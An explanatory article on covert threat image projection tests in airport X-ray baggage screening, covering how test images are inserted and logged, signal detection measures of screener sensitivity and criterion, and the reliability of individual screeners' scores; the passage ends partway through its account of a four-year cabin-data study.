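# Covert Test Images in Security Screening: Measuring How Well Individual Screeners Detect Threats

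## What are covert test images, and how does the system work?

Threat image projection, or TIP, is software that inserts stored X-ray images of weapons and bombs into the images a baggage screener inspects during normal work. It records whether the screener reports the threat, then shows a message that it was a test. An image with an inserted threat is a test image, and one showing of it to a screener is a test event. Most airports worldwide run such systems, according to *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025). The tests give screeners practice and feedback that real threats are too rare to provide. They also record how many threats each screener catches over time. Airports, security companies and governments use that record for quality control and often to judge individual screeners.

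An ordinary work record can't show how well a screener detects bombs, because real bombs hardly ever turn up. *Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection with the CTX 5000* (Cormier and Fobes, 1996), a trial plan for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), described the search for explosives as a task in which the signal "almost never occurs". *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed four years of test results from cabin baggage checkpoints at a European airport. The average screener there met 345 test events in half a year, and the software tested screeners on 2.9% of bags, so the average screener checked roughly 12,000 bags in that time. If none of those bags held a real bomb, an excellent screener and an inattentive one would both have a record of zero missed bombs.

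The bags that screeners do stop are not much more informative. Many of the rejections at that airport were for liquids over the 100 ml limit or electronics left in bags, and skill at spotting these is weak evidence of skill at spotting detonators. Missed weapons provide even less data, because a passenger who has carried a gun through a checkpoint has no reason to mention it, so the miss normally goes unrecorded. TIP avoids this problem by using software to insert the threats, so their presence is certain.

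### One test event, step by step

A US patent filed in 1998 and granted in 2005, which Google Patents lists as *Threat image projection system*, shows the whole sequence in a flow chart. The screener types a user number and then a passcode. The screener's name then appears on the monitor, so that a supervisor can check that the right person is logged in. All later scoring depends on this step, because nobody can match results from a shared login to individual screeners. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners moved between checkpoint positions about every 20 minutes and logged in under their own ID each time they reached the X-ray station.

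When a bag enters the machine, the software adds one to its bag count and checks whether a test is due. An administrator sets in advance the average ratio of tests to bags and how much the spacing between tests varies. In the patent, the schedule depends on the number of bags rather than the time, so there are few tests in a quiet hour. If a test is due, the software picks a threat from the library according to percentages the administrator has set for each category. In the patent's example, 30% of the tests are bombs, 20% are guns, 10% are knives and 10% are hazardous materials. The other 30% are complete images of bags that already contain a threat.

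The software then checks whether the item fits inside the bag and cancels the projection if it doesn't, because an oversized item, such as a rifle in a purse, would immediately give the test away. The screener may already have glimpsed part of the item, so the software displays a message that a projection failed.

If the item does fit, the software places it at a random position in the bag and merges the two X-ray images. This is harder than pasting one picture onto another because overlapping objects in an X-ray image show through each other. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that the software has to work out the inserted item's colour and brightness from its material and density and those of everything it overlaps. It also has to process the item in the same way as the bag, for instance by sharpening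 the edges equally. The result does not always look realistic.

From then on the screener has a limited time to respond; the patent suggests six seconds. The system records a hit if the screener presses the "threat" button in time and a miss if the time runs out, and it displays a message in both cases. The European Union's 2015 aviation security rules require the message to appear with the test image, without covering the bag, and to stay on the screen until the screener clears it. A screener who missed a knife therefore gets another look at the image that contained it.

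If the screener presses the button when no test is under way, the system displays a different message to indicate this, and the suspicion then concerns the passenger's own belongings. At the airport in the study by Buser and colleagues, staff followed up such alarms with a manual search or with equipment that detects traces of explosives. After a hit on a test image, the screener has to inspect the image again without the inserted item, because the bag belongs to a real passenger and could hold a real threat.

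Finally, the system logs the event. In the FAA trial system that Cormier and Fobes describe, the log file recorded which screener was on duty, when the image appeared, the type of alarm, and the time and result of the screener's decision. Storage was limited in the 1990s. In the patent on Google Patents, the machine displays a reminder if nobody has downloaded the results for 30 days and an urgent one after 60 days. After 90 days, it scans no more bags until somebody downloads them. Supervisors, company managers and FAA officials could open reports on a named screener, but screeners could not open them with their own logins.

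### Four outcomes

Every decision about a bag image falls into one of four categories from signal detection theory, the standard framework in psychology for studying decisions under uncertainty.

| | Screener raises the alarm | Screener lets the bag pass |
|---|---|---|
| **The image contains a threat** | Hit | Miss |
| **The image contains no threat** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

A screener's hit rate is the share of threats they report, and their false alarm rate is the share of harmless bags they report as containing a threat. Both matter, because a screener who reported every bag would have a perfect hit rate without distinguishing threats from harmless bags. Whether a TIP system can measure both rates depends on the kind of test image it uses.

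### Single objects and whole bags

Covert test images come in two kinds. A fictional threat item is a stored image of a single threat object, such as a pistol, which the software projects into the X-ray image of a real bag. A combined threat image is a stored X-ray image of an entire bag that already contains a threat.

Cabin checkpoints have generally used the first kind, and checked baggage screening the second. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, explain that screeners at a cabin checkpoint can see the passengers and their luggage, so they would easily recognize an image of a suitcase nobody brought as a fake. Many checked baggage screeners work away from the passengers, so they cannot tell that the bag does not exist. The European Union rules of 2015 allow airports to use whole-bag images only where screeners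 cannot see the bags going into the machine. Under that wording, a cabin checkpoint could also use them if its screeners sat in a separate room.

Only whole-bag images allow harmless test bags. Counting a false alarm requires knowing that the bag was harmless, and the people who build the image library know what is in each stored bag. They can include the same bag twice, once with a bomb and once without, and the system can score the screener's answer to each. With a fictional threat item, the software adds a threat, such as a gun, to the image of a passenger's bag. Nobody knows for certain what is in that bag, so the software cannot guarantee that it is free of real guns.

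When a cabin screener raises the alarm and the software has inserted nothing, the system registers an alarm outside the tests. That alarm is a hit if the bag holds a real threat, such as a knife, and a false alarm if it doesn't, but Hofer and Schwaninger point out that the reports they worked with did not separate the two. Those reports also did not record the bags that screeners had correctly let through. The patent on Google Patents does list false alarms and correct rejections among the data that the machine stores, but for real passengers' bags these entries rest on the assumption that every bag without a projection is harmless. That assumption is very safe for bombs but much less so for pocket knives. In practice, cabin tests give dependable counts only for the top row of the table.

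The two kinds also differ in how much they control difficulty. A combined threat image shows every screener the same bomb in the same place in the same bag. The system inserts a fictional threat item at random into the image of whatever bag is passing, so one screener may see a pistol alone in a tray while another has to find the same pistol behind a laptop charger.

The FAA trial used the CTX 5000, a scanner for checked bags made by the company InVision. It used computed tomography, the slice-by-slice imaging used in hospitals, to search for explosives automatically, and it raised an alarm on many more bags than staff could open. Screeners looked at each of those bags and decided whether the alarm was genuine. A test image therefore had to come with an alarm and the details that normally accompany one. The harmless test bags were bags that had set off a false alarm, and a supervisor could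 adjust the mix of true and false alarms.

### The library and the test rate

The airport that Buser and colleagues studied had two types of X-ray machine, each with its own library of about 1,000 images. In each library, 600 to 650 images showed bombs, and the rest showed guns, knives and other prohibited items. Every object appeared in four images from different angles, so each library covered only about 250 objects. The airport said it replaced at least 10% of the images every year.

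Those numbers imply a fair amount of repetition. An average screener there would see about 690 test events a year, roughly half from each library. If the software drew evenly from all the images, each object would appear between one and two times a year, though often at a new angle and nearly always in a different bag.

Checked-baggage libraries need a different design because each entry is a complete image. For the library that Hofer and Schwaninger used, police experts picked 64 home-made bombs to represent the main types. Each bomb went into eight bags, which X-ray screening experts had rated for difficulty, and the library also included each bag without its bomb. That makes 64 × 8 × 2 = 1,024 images (the paper prints 1,028), half of them harmless. With one test for every 30 bags, a screener could check more than 30,000 bags before an image had to repeat. In practice, images repeated sooner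 because the software chose them at random and did not track which ones each screener had seen.

A screener who remembers an image no longer has to search it. The FAA planned to test whether screeners recognised repeated images, because its library was small. European Union rules require systems that use whole-bag images to make reasonably sure that no screener sees the same one twice within 12 months. In the United Kingdom, a contractor, QinetiQ, supplies the source material for cabin tests. *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*, the company's own description of its service, says that QinetiQ creates and manages the set of threat items, reviews the libraries that other companies make from them, and sends the aviation regulator and the transport ministry a monthly analysis of airports' results.

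Airports usually test between 1% and 4% of bags. Hofer and Schwaninger worked with rates of one test in 50 cabin bags and one in 30 checked bags, and the rate at the airport in the later study was 2.9%, or about one in 34. More tests provide more data on each screener and more practice, but after every hit on a cabin test, the bag needs a second look while the queue waits. Under the FAA trial plan, the trial could succeed only if the tests caused no operationally significant delay.

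### In what sense the test is covert

The screeners in the study by Buser and colleagues knew that TIP monitored their detection performance, and feedback messages would have made the monitoring hard to hide. They did not know which image would be the next test. European Union rules forbid any sign that a projection is coming or has taken place until the message appears. The varied spacing of the tests and the check on size also help keep screeners from knowing which images are tests.

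For their 2022 study, Riz à Porta and colleagues asked nine screeners whether anything outside the image ever revealed a test, such as a noise from the computer or a slight lag while it processed the picture. All nine said no. The group was small, and their answer does not cover clues within the image, where some inserted items do look artificial. Cormier and Fobes had earlier proposed a check that does not rely on anyone's memory. Screeners on the CTX 5000 would see two kinds of harmless bags, real ones that had set off the machine's alarm and inserted ones that imitated them. If screeners called the inserted ones suspect more often, something about those images was probably revealing that they were inserted.

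Covert test images are easy to confuse with role-player tests, which are also often called covert tests. In a role-player test, a person tries to carry a real or simulated prohibited item past security. At the airport in the study by Buser and colleagues, the organisers recruited people and told them what to carry and where to hide it, either in a bag or on the body. The organisers recorded the type of item, its location, the checkpoint and the difficulty of the test. Afterwards they discussed the outcome with the screeners involved, and the quality control team reviewed the X-ray image to reassess the difficulty.

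Role-player tests cover much more of the checkpoint than TIP does, because screeners can also find a hidden item in a pat-down or a manual bag search. They use real objects in real bags, so artificial-looking images are not a concern. However, they are expensive. According to the patent on Google Patents, screeners come to recognise returning testers and pay more attention when they approach, so an airport needs a supply of new testers. Details of the tests can also leak. The Congressional Research Service's *Airport Passenger Screening* (2009), a background report for the US Congress, recounts that in 2004 screeners at the airport in Jackson, Mississippi, learned in advance the testers' gender and race and where the test items would be.

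As a result, role-player tests are few. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) planned somewhat more than 2,500 of them a year at passenger checkpoints in 2008 and 2009. It had about 30,000 checkpoint screeners at the time, or roughly twelve for each planned test. Individual airports ran additional tests. In the European data, screeners who had taken any role-player tests at the X-ray station averaged two or three over four years, while the average in the comparison was more than 1,000 test images per screener. Of the two methods, only test images could provide enough data for a statistical picture of one person's work.

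### Where the method came from

The idea is older than airport screening. In 1964 the psychologist Donald Broadbent remarked that people had often suggested mixing artificial signals with real ones to make radar monitors and industrial inspectors more efficient. He was writing about ways to help people do the job better, which psychologists later studied in experiments, and not about grading them.

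Airport TIP grew out of the US Aviation Security Improvement Act of 1990, which directed the FAA to improve the human side of airport security. The agency responded with a programme called the Screener Proficiency Evaluation and Reporting System, which consisted of TIP and computer-based training away from the job. By September 1996, Cormier and Fobes had completed the plan for a checked-baggage trial at San Francisco, Atlanta and Manila. The trial was meant to test whether TIP improves and maintains screeners' ability to detect home-made bombs, and whether supervisors can use it to monitor individual screeners effectively.

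To answer the first question, the plan proposed a before-and-after comparison. Newly trained screeners would take a test away from the baggage line, work for eight hours without inserted images and two weeks with them, and then take a second test of similar difficulty. To meet the minimum standard, the second score only had to roughly equal the first. The pilot phase had only three or four screeners, and the plan warned against generalising from so few people and sites.

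According to the plan, only a test away from the line, with the same images for everyone, could establish how good an individual screener was. During covert testing, screeners sometimes settled an alarm together with a supervisor, or a supervisor overruled them, so a logged result might not belong to the person named. Nobody could guarantee that a particular screener would be on duty when a particular image came up. The real bags and machine alarms around the tests also differed from one screener to the next. The plan acknowledged that threats are far more common in a test away from the line than at work, which can change how readily people raise the alarm.

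The FAA put TIP into service in 1999 with a library of about 200 images. According to the Congressional Research Service, its use stopped after September 11, 2001, because of concern that screeners' responses to test images would add to delays at a time of heightened alert. The TSA brought it back in 2003 with a much larger library, which it considered more representative of the weapons and hiding places terrorists might use.

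## Which number best describes a screener's ability?

Airports usually summarize a screener's TIP results with one number, the hit rate. It is easy to calculate and explain, but a screener could reach 100% by rejecting every bag. No airport would tolerate that for long, because staff would have to search every bag, but milder forms of the habit are harder to notice. Hofer and Schwaninger (2004), in *Reliable and Valid Measures of Threat Detection Performance in X-ray Screening*, describe an anxious screener who gets a high hit rate mainly by rejecting most bags, while the queue at the checkpoint grows.

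In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) asked professional screeners to check images of bags under two instructions. When told to decide as they would at work, the screeners caught 79% of the prohibited items they knew from training and rejected 9% of harmless bags. When told to be more suspicious, the same people caught 90% of those items but rejected 25% of harmless bags. Judged by hit rate alone, they would seem to have become much better screeners within half an hour. For someone who checks 12,000 bags in half a year, roughly the average at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the higher rejection rate would mean about 3,000 needless searches instead of about 1,100.

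A screener's hit rate depends on both sensitivity, the ability to tell threats from harmless bags, and the criterion, the amount of evidence the screener requires before raising an alarm. Signal detection theory provides separate measures of the two.

### Evidence and the criterion

The theory simplifies by assuming that everything a screener sees and remembers while looking at a bag adds up to a single quantity, the strength of the evidence that the bag contains a threat. Wires beside a dense block produce a lot of evidence, and a folded shirt produces very little. Harmless bags vary, since a hair dryer looks more suspicious than a paperback, and a chart of the evidence from thousands of harmless bags would form a bell curve. Bags with threats form a second bell curve further up the scale. The two curves overlap because some harmless bags look more suspicious than some bags with well-hidden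 bombs.

The criterion is a cut-off point on this scale. The screener raises the alarm for every bag above it and lets every bag below it pass. The hit rate is the share of the threat curve above the cut-off, and the false alarm rate is the share of the harmless curve above it. Lowering the cut-off raises both rates. As long as the curves overlap, no cut-off avoids both misses and false alarms. Hofer and Schwaninger give the example of the day after the September 11 attacks, when many screeners began to reject bags at the slightest doubt. These screeners caught more threats and stopped more harmless bags, with little change in their ability to tell the two apart.

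A low hit rate can come from poor sensitivity or a strict criterion, and the two call for different remedies. Screeners with good sensitivity and a very strict criterion may only need to be told to stop more bags. Screeners who cannot tell a detonator from a pen need training, because the same advice would mostly lead them to do more searches. Even a screener with high sensitivity can still miss many bombs if their criterion is strict.

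### From two rates to one score

The most common measure of sensitivity is d′ (pronounced "d prime"), the distance between the centres of the two curves. Its formula uses a function called z, which converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre. The z of 0.5 is 0, the z of 0.84 is about 1, and the z of 0.16 is about −1.

Suppose that both curves have a standard deviation of 1, that the harmless curve is centred on 0 and the threat curve on d′, and that the screener's cut-off is at k. With H for the hit rate and F for the false alarm rate, z(F) equals −k and z(H) equals d′ − k. Subtracting the first from the second removes k, and with it the screener's readiness to raise alarms:

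d′ = z(H) − z(F)

A screener who rejects harmless and dangerous bags equally often has a d′ of 0, the score for guessing. If a screener rejects every bag, both rates are 1 and z is infinite, so researchers adjust such extreme values slightly. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) applied a common rule that replaces a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of bags used to calculate the rate. On a test with 64 dangerous and 64 harmless bags, both rates become 0.992 and d′ is 0.

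The same two rates also give the criterion, c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2. It is 0 when the cut-off lies halfway between the centres of the curves, positive for a screener who is reluctant to raise alarms and negative for one who is quick to raise them. In the experiment by Sterchi and colleagues, the average rates for familiar items give a c of about 0.27 under the normal instruction and −0.30 under the suspicious one.

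A second popular measure, A′ ("A prime"), comes from a different picture. If a screener's criterion moved gradually from very strict to very lax, a plot of the hit rate against the false alarm rate would trace a curve, known as the receiver operating characteristic or ROC curve. The area under it is 0.5 for pure guessing and 1 for perfect detection. Usually only one point on the curve is known, and A′ estimates the whole area from that point:

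A′ = 0.5 + [(H − F)(1 + H − F)] / [4H(1 − F)]

This version applies when the hit rate is at least as high as the false alarm rate. The formula for A′ assumes a particular shape for the whole curve, as the formula for d′ does, because nobody can infer a curve from one point without assuming something about its shape. Researchers often chose A′ because bell curves do not appear in its formula, so it seemed not to assume them. Hofer and Schwaninger recommended using it alongside d′ for that reason, although they warned that it is not truly independent of the criterion.

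Both formulas imply a symmetrical curve. A screener who catches 90% of threats and rejects 25% of harmless bags gets the same d′ and A′ as one who catches 75% and rejects 10%. Whether the two are equally able depends on how real hit rates change when the criterion moves, which only an experiment can show.

### When the two curves differ in width

The derivation of d′ assumed that both bell curves are equally wide, which is doubtful for X-ray images. Threats range from obvious, like a pistol lying flat in a half-empty bag, to nearly invisible, like a knife seen end-on behind a laptop. The evidence may therefore vary more across bags with threats than across harmless bags. Sterchi and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for the pattern in their results.

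If the threat curve is wider, a change of criterion moves the two rates by different amounts. Researchers express the difference in width as s, the standard deviation of the harmless curve divided by that of the threat curve. Plotting z(H) against z(F) gives a straight line with slope s. An s of 1 means the curves are equally wide, and an s of 0.6 means the threat curve is about 1.7 times as wide as the harmless one.

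If a screener lowers the criterion by one standard deviation of the harmless curve, z(F) rises by 1. The threat curve is wider, so the same step is only 0.6 of its standard deviations, and z(H) rises by 0.6. d′ therefore falls by 0.4, even though neither curve has moved.

The measure d_a corrects for this by including the slope:

d_a = √[2 / (1 + s²)] × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

The second bracket is constant along a line of slope s, so moving the criterion no longer changes the score. The square root expresses the distance between the centres in units of the root mean square of the two widths, which is a kind of average. If s is 1, the formula reduces to d′.

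### What happened when screeners changed their criterion

The first experiment by Sterchi and colleagues tested whether each measure stays constant when only the criterion changes. It reused data from an earlier study in which 31 certified screeners from an international airport each judged 128 bag images. Half the images contained a gun, a knife, a home-made bomb or another prohibited item. Half of those items came from the airport's training system and the other half were new to the screeners, which gave the researchers an easier and a harder set.

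In two of the four blocks, the screeners decided as they would at a checkpoint. In the other two, they were told to pass a bag only if they could recognise every object in it as harmless. The researchers wanted to know what happens to the measures when people change their criterion, so they excluded ten of the 31 screeners, who hardly rejected more bags under the second instruction. The table shows the averages for the remaining 21, with the slope in d_a set to 0.6.

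| Items and instruction | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | A′ | d_a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Familiar, normal** | .79 | .09 | 2.25 | .916 | 2.03 |
| **Familiar, suspicious** | .90 | .25 | 2.01 | .899 | 2.08 |
| **New, normal** | .58 | .09 | 1.63 | .851 | 1.28 |
| **New, suspicious** | .71 | .25 | 1.27 | .817 | 1.19 |

Both d′ and A′ fell significantly for both sets of items, so anyone using either measure would have concluded that the suspicious instruction made people worse at telling threats from harmless bags. The changes in d_a were small and not significant.

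The averages for familiar items illustrate the arithmetic. Under the normal instruction, z(0.79) is 0.806 and z(0.09) is −1.341, so d′ is about 2.15. Under the suspicious one, z(0.90) is 1.282 and z(0.25) is −0.674, so d′ is about 1.96. With a slope of 0.6, d_a rises from 1.213 × (0.806 + 0.6 × 1.341), or about 1.95, to 1.213 × (1.282 + 0.6 × 0.674), or about 2.04. These figures show the same pattern as the table but differ slightly from it because the researchers calculated each person's scores first, adjusting for extreme rates, and then averaged them.

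The instruction seems to have changed the screeners' criterion rather than their ability. An eye tracker, which gave usable data for 18 people, showed that their gaze landed on the threats about equally often under both instructions, so the difference probably arose when they decided and not when they searched. They also took an average of 11.2 seconds instead of 6.8 to pass a harmless bag correctly, but extra time should improve detection if it has any effect, so it cannot explain why d′ and A′ fell.

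The evidence that d_a stayed constant is weaker. A non-significant change among 21 people could still reflect a modest real one, and d_a for the new items fell from 1.28 to 1.19. In the claim's favour, Sterchi and colleagues took the slope of 0.6 from earlier laboratory studies, which had shifted people's criteria by making threats rarer or more common, rather than choosing it to fit their own results. A useful measure must also respond to real differences in difficulty, and d′, A′ and d_a all differed clearly between familiar and new items.

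### Measuring the slope itself

The first experiment could not estimate the slope precisely because each person provided only two points. For familiar items, the mean slope was 0.62, with a confidence interval from 0.34 to 1.04. This interval includes 1, the slope expected if the widths were equal.

The second experiment therefore used confidence ratings. Sterchi and colleagues showed 124 cabin baggage screeners 128 images, half of which contained a gun, a knife, a bomb or explosive material. None of the items came from the airport's training system. After each decision, the screeners rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Combining the two possible answers with the five confidence levels gives a ten-step scale from "certainly harmless" to "certainly a threat". The researchers could then calculate what each screener's hit and false alarm rates would have been with the criterion set between any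 two neighbouring steps. This gives nine points per screener instead of one, and nobody has to change their criterion during the test.

Two people's ratings were unusable, in one case because the person had given the maximum confidence every time. The other 122 caught 70% of the threats on average and rejected 7% of the harmless bags. Their mean slope was 0.54, with a confidence interval from 0.50 to 0.60, and the median was 0.50. A slope of 0.54 means that the threat curve was almost twice as wide as the harmless one, so it is very hard to argue that the two widths were equal.

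The method relies more on signal detection theory than the first experiment did, because it assumes that a confidence rating shows what a person would have decided with a different criterion. The two experiments complement each other, since the first used real decisions from a small group and the second used hypothetical cut-offs from a large one. Both led to slopes of roughly 0.5 to 0.6.

Multiple points also make it possible to calculate A_g, which needs no slope. It is the area under the curve formed by joining the points with straight lines. In the first experiment it barely changed, from .894 to .906 for familiar items and from .799 to .793 for new ones. However, it requires confidence ratings and probably many trials, and asking for a rating after every bag would be awkward while passengers are waiting.

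### How far a single slope can be trusted

Sterchi and colleagues advise against using a slope of 0.5 or 0.6 everywhere. One reason is that on any line with a slope below 1, the false alarm rate exceeds the hit rate beyond some point. That point is too extreme to matter for a good screener, but it can fall within the normal range for a poor one. If a weak screener's line had a slope of 0.5 and passed through a z(H) of 0.3 where z(F) is 0, the crossing would come at a false alarm rate of about 73%. Beyond it, the screener would supposedly stop a larger share of harmless bags than of bombs, which makes little sense. The slope probably moves towards 1 as sensitivity falls, a pattern researchers have repeatedly found in memory experiments.

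The slope also varies between tasks. One baggage experiment that Sterchi and colleagues review suggests a slope above 1, and several others found no significant change in d′ when the criterion moved. In simpler tasks, the curves tend to be closer in width. *Stage 2 Registered Report*, a study of confidence in visual perception, found a median slope of 0.86 in one detection experiment.

It is also uncertain whether the ROC is a straight line on the z scale. In their 2004 paper, Hofer and Schwaninger analysed 62 people who judged difficult images of home-made bombs and rated their confidence, before and after a training course. The ROC curves looked more like two straight lines meeting at a corner than smooth arcs. That shape fits a rival to signal detection theory called two-state low-threshold theory, in which an image either does or does not put the observer into a "detect" state, and the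 observer may answer yes or no in either state. This theory has no single number for sensitivity, which is a serious drawback for anyone who needs to score people. In the later experiment, which had more people and a wider range of weapons, the ROCs were approximately straight on the z scale, as signal detection theory predicts. Both papers relied partly on curves averaged over many people, which can distort their shape.

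In the 2004 data, d′ correlated with A′ at between .75 and .80, and with the hit rate at between .74 and .78. The measures agreed closely enough that all of them showed training helped. But correlations of this size leave plenty of room for two screeners to swap places in a ranking when the measure changes, so the choice of measure matters a great deal to someone near a pass mark.

The errors are also systematic, because hit rate favours screeners who raise many alarms and d′ favours those who raise few. Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau (2026), in *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time*, reanalysed 11 datasets from 1,152 people who looked for faint patterns or letters. The average d′ was 1.85, while the average d_a from confidence ratings was 1.43. The stricter a person's criterion, the more d′ exceeded d_a. Both errors appear in the airport experiment, where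 the suspicious instruction raised the same people's hit rate for familiar items but lowered their d′. Rare targets make strict criteria more common, according to the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues, so the bias in d′ is likely to matter at real checkpoints.

Sterchi and colleagues recommend a sensible routine that starts with comparing screeners' hit rates and false alarm rates. A screener with a higher hit rate and a lower false alarm rate than another is better, and no formula is needed. If one screener has a higher hit rate but also a higher false alarm rate, they recommend calculating d_a twice, once with a slope of 0.5 and once with a slope of 1, which gives d′. The true slope probably lies between the two.

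For the group averages with familiar items, sensitivity falls from 2.15 to 1.96 if the slope is 1 but rises from 1.87 to 2.05 if the slope is 0.5, so the rates provide no good evidence that sensitivity changed. An imaginary screener with a hit rate of 85% and a false alarm rate of 30% would catch more threats than the group did under the normal instruction, when the rates were 79% and 9%. However, this screener's sensitivity would be clearly lower with either slope, at about 1.56 with a slope of 1 and 1.64 with a slope of 0.5, so the extra hits would come from a greater readiness to raise alarms.

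Response times may be an easier way to estimate the slope than confidence ratings. Miyoshi and colleagues used them on the assumption that people answer faster when the evidence is stronger. The resulting d_a values correlated at .88 on average with those from confidence ratings. Checked baggage systems that time each decision might be able to use the same method. But it would first need testing on bag images, because most of the participants were looking for striped patterns on a screen, and the time a screener spends on a suitcase also depends on how much is in it.

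### The missing false alarm rate

All these measures require a false alarm rate, which cabin baggage TIP does not provide because nobody knows for certain what is in real passengers' bags. Non-test alarms, which screeners raise outside the tests, include false alarms, but also genuine finds, such as a pocket knife, and justified stops for liquids or laptops.

The denominator of the alarm rate is also missing. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) had to estimate how many bags each screener had checked from the average of one test in 50 bags, because their cabin reports left out correct rejections. If a screener saw 400 tests and raised 1,000 other alarms, that ratio implies about 20,000 bags and an alarm rate of 5%. If the screener actually saw one test in 40 bags, the total would be 16,000 bags and the rate 6.25%.

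Even these rough figures differed widely between screeners, with non-test alarm rates ranging from 0% to 19% among 333 cabin screeners over seven months. Part of that range may reflect the passengers rather than the screeners, because someone who works mainly on holiday flights will probably see more forbidden bottles of sun cream. But the criterion very probably played a part too, and the hit rate cannot show how much. Suppose two screeners both caught 90% of the test images, but their true rates of alarms on harmless bags were 2% and 19%. An airport that looked only at hit rates would treat them as equals, although their d′ scores would be about 3.3 and 2.2. With a slope of 0.6, their d_a scores would be about 3.0 and 2.2.

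Hofer and Schwaninger proposed that staff separately record each non-test alarm that turned out to be a real threat. The airport would add these finds to the screener's hits and subtract them from the non-test alarms, leaving only the false alarms. It could then calculate d′ or A′ from the corrected rates.

The subtraction is sound, provided that staff log the result of every bag search and link it to the right screener. They would also need a separate category for liquids and electronics, which are neither threats nor mistakes. The addition is more questionable, because the record would include the real knives a screener finds but not the ones they miss, making the corrected hit rate too high. For bombs the effect would be negligible. For small knives, which passengers do carry by accident, it would be safer to take the hit rate from test images alone and use the search results only to correct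 the false alarm count.

Twenty years after that proposal, Buser and colleagues still had to use hit rates because the TIP system at their airport gave only total counts of the other bags that screeners had rejected. Harmless test images avoid this problem in checked baggage screening. The 74 checked baggage screeners in the 2005 study also differed widely in how often they rejected these harmless images.

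## How many tests does it take to judge one person?

The calculations so far treated a screener's hit rate as known, but an airport can only estimate it from a sample of tests, and luck affects every sample. A good screener might get four hard-to-spot knives in a week and finish the month with a 70% hit rate, while a weaker colleague gets a run of easy images, such as pistols lying flat in half-empty bags. Using d′ or d_a instead of the hit rate does not solve this problem. The airport needs enough tests per person for the luck to even out, and test theory offers a way to work out how many.

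### True scores and error

Classical test theory, the usual statistical framework for psychological tests, treats every observed score X as the sum of a true score T and an error e:

X = T + e

The true score is the average a person would reach over an endless series of such tests. It may differ from the share of real bombs the person would catch. The error is the difference between one score and that average, caused by things such as an easy image or a moment's distraction. The theory assumes that errors average zero and are unrelated to the true scores and to each other.

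Under these assumptions, the variance of the scores in a group (the square of their standard deviation) is the variance of the true scores plus the variance of the errors. Reliability is the true part as a share of the total:

reliability = σ²_T / (σ²_T + σ²_e)

A reliability of 0.8 means that 80% of the variance in screeners' scores comes from real differences between them and 20% from chance. If reliability were 0, ranking the screeners by score would put them in random order.

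Buser and colleagues take their minimum values for reliability from textbooks on testing. A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first indication, for instance to divide screeners into two similar groups before a trial of new equipment. If the score has consequences for the person, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. These values are conventions, and nobody derived them from the harm done by retraining a good screener or leaving a poor one at the machine.

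### Estimating reliability from two halves

Nobody can observe a true score, so researchers estimate reliability indirectly. In the split-half method, they divide each person's tests into two groups, score each group, and correlate the two scores across people. A person's true score contributes to both halves, while the errors in one half are unrelated to those in the other. The correlation therefore equals the reliability, which is defined as the share of variance that comes from true scores.

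However, it is the reliability of a test half as long as the real one, and shorter tests are less reliable. The Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown each published in 1910, corrects for this. Averaging over k times as many tests leaves the variance of the true scores unchanged but divides the error variance by k. If r₁ is the reliability of the original test, the reliability of the longer one is

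r₂ = k × r₁ / [1 + (k − 1) × r₁]

For example, if the two halves correlate at 0.5, k is 2 and the full test has a reliability of 1 / 1.5, or 0.67. Rearranging the formula gives the number of tests an airport would need for a given reliability.

The theory may not suit TIP. It was developed for questionnaires and school tests, in which everybody answers the same items. Cabin screeners all see different images, in different numbers, over months in which their skill may change. The assumption about errors is also only roughly true for hit rates, because chance affects the hit rate of a screener who catches 98% of threats less than that of one who catches 75%. Whether the formula works for TIP therefore needs to be checked against airport records.

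### Early results from cabin and checked baggage

Hofer and Schwaninger made the first such attempt in 2005. They compared their 333 cabin screeners' hit rates on even and odd days. With one month of data, the correlation averaged .19, and with all seven months it was still only .33. They also compared successive periods, such as the first three months with the next three, and found correlations between .32 and .58. They concluded that these records were not reliable enough for assessing individuals.

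The results from their 74 checked baggage screeners were much better. The correlation between even and odd days was .70 with one month of data, above .9 with six months or more, and .94 with all 16 months. The correlation between successive periods was lower, at .60 between the first and second months and .75 between the first eight months and the next eight. One would expect this if some screeners improve or get worse over time, because even and odd days share those changes and successive periods do not. In the cabin data, the correlations were higher between successive periods than between even and odd days, and the paper does not explain why.

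Hofer and Schwaninger suggest two explanations for the gap between the groups. The first is a ceiling effect in the cabin data. Hit rates there were very high and hardly differed between people, probably because the screeners had practised with the same image library for several weeks before measurement began. The checked baggage screeners had practised too, but with different images from those in the study, and their library was harder.

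The other explanation is that the checked baggage tests used whole-bag images, which are equally difficult for everyone, while projecting weapons into passing cabin bags added a lot of random variation.

A higher test rate is unlikely to be the reason. Half of the checked baggage test images were harmless, so checked baggage screeners saw an inserted bomb in about one bag in 60, while cabin baggage screeners saw an inserted threat in one bag in 50.

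Buser and colleagues point out that the 2005 study did not apply the Spearman–Brown correction, so its correlations describe half-length tests. The correction raises the .33 for seven months of cabin data to about .50, and the .58 to about .73, just above the lowest minimum.

The cabin figures also fit the formula badly. Starting from .19 for one month, the formula predicts a correlation of .62 for seven months, almost twice what the study found. The study did not account for how many tests each person had taken, and the two halves were different sizes, so they are a poor guide to what more testing would achieve.

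### Four years of cabin records

Buser and colleagues had far more data, with 1,199,838 test events from 728 cabin screeners between July 2015 and June 2019. They analysed each half-year separately because airports and authorities often review scores every six months.

The researchers ordered each screener's tests chronologically and paired each test with the next one. To estimate the reliability of a given number of tests, they drew pairs at random, split each pair between two halves, and correlated the two halves' hit rates across all screeners. They repeated this 10,000 times and averaged the results. Because paired tests were consecutive, both halves covered the same weeks and much the same conditions.

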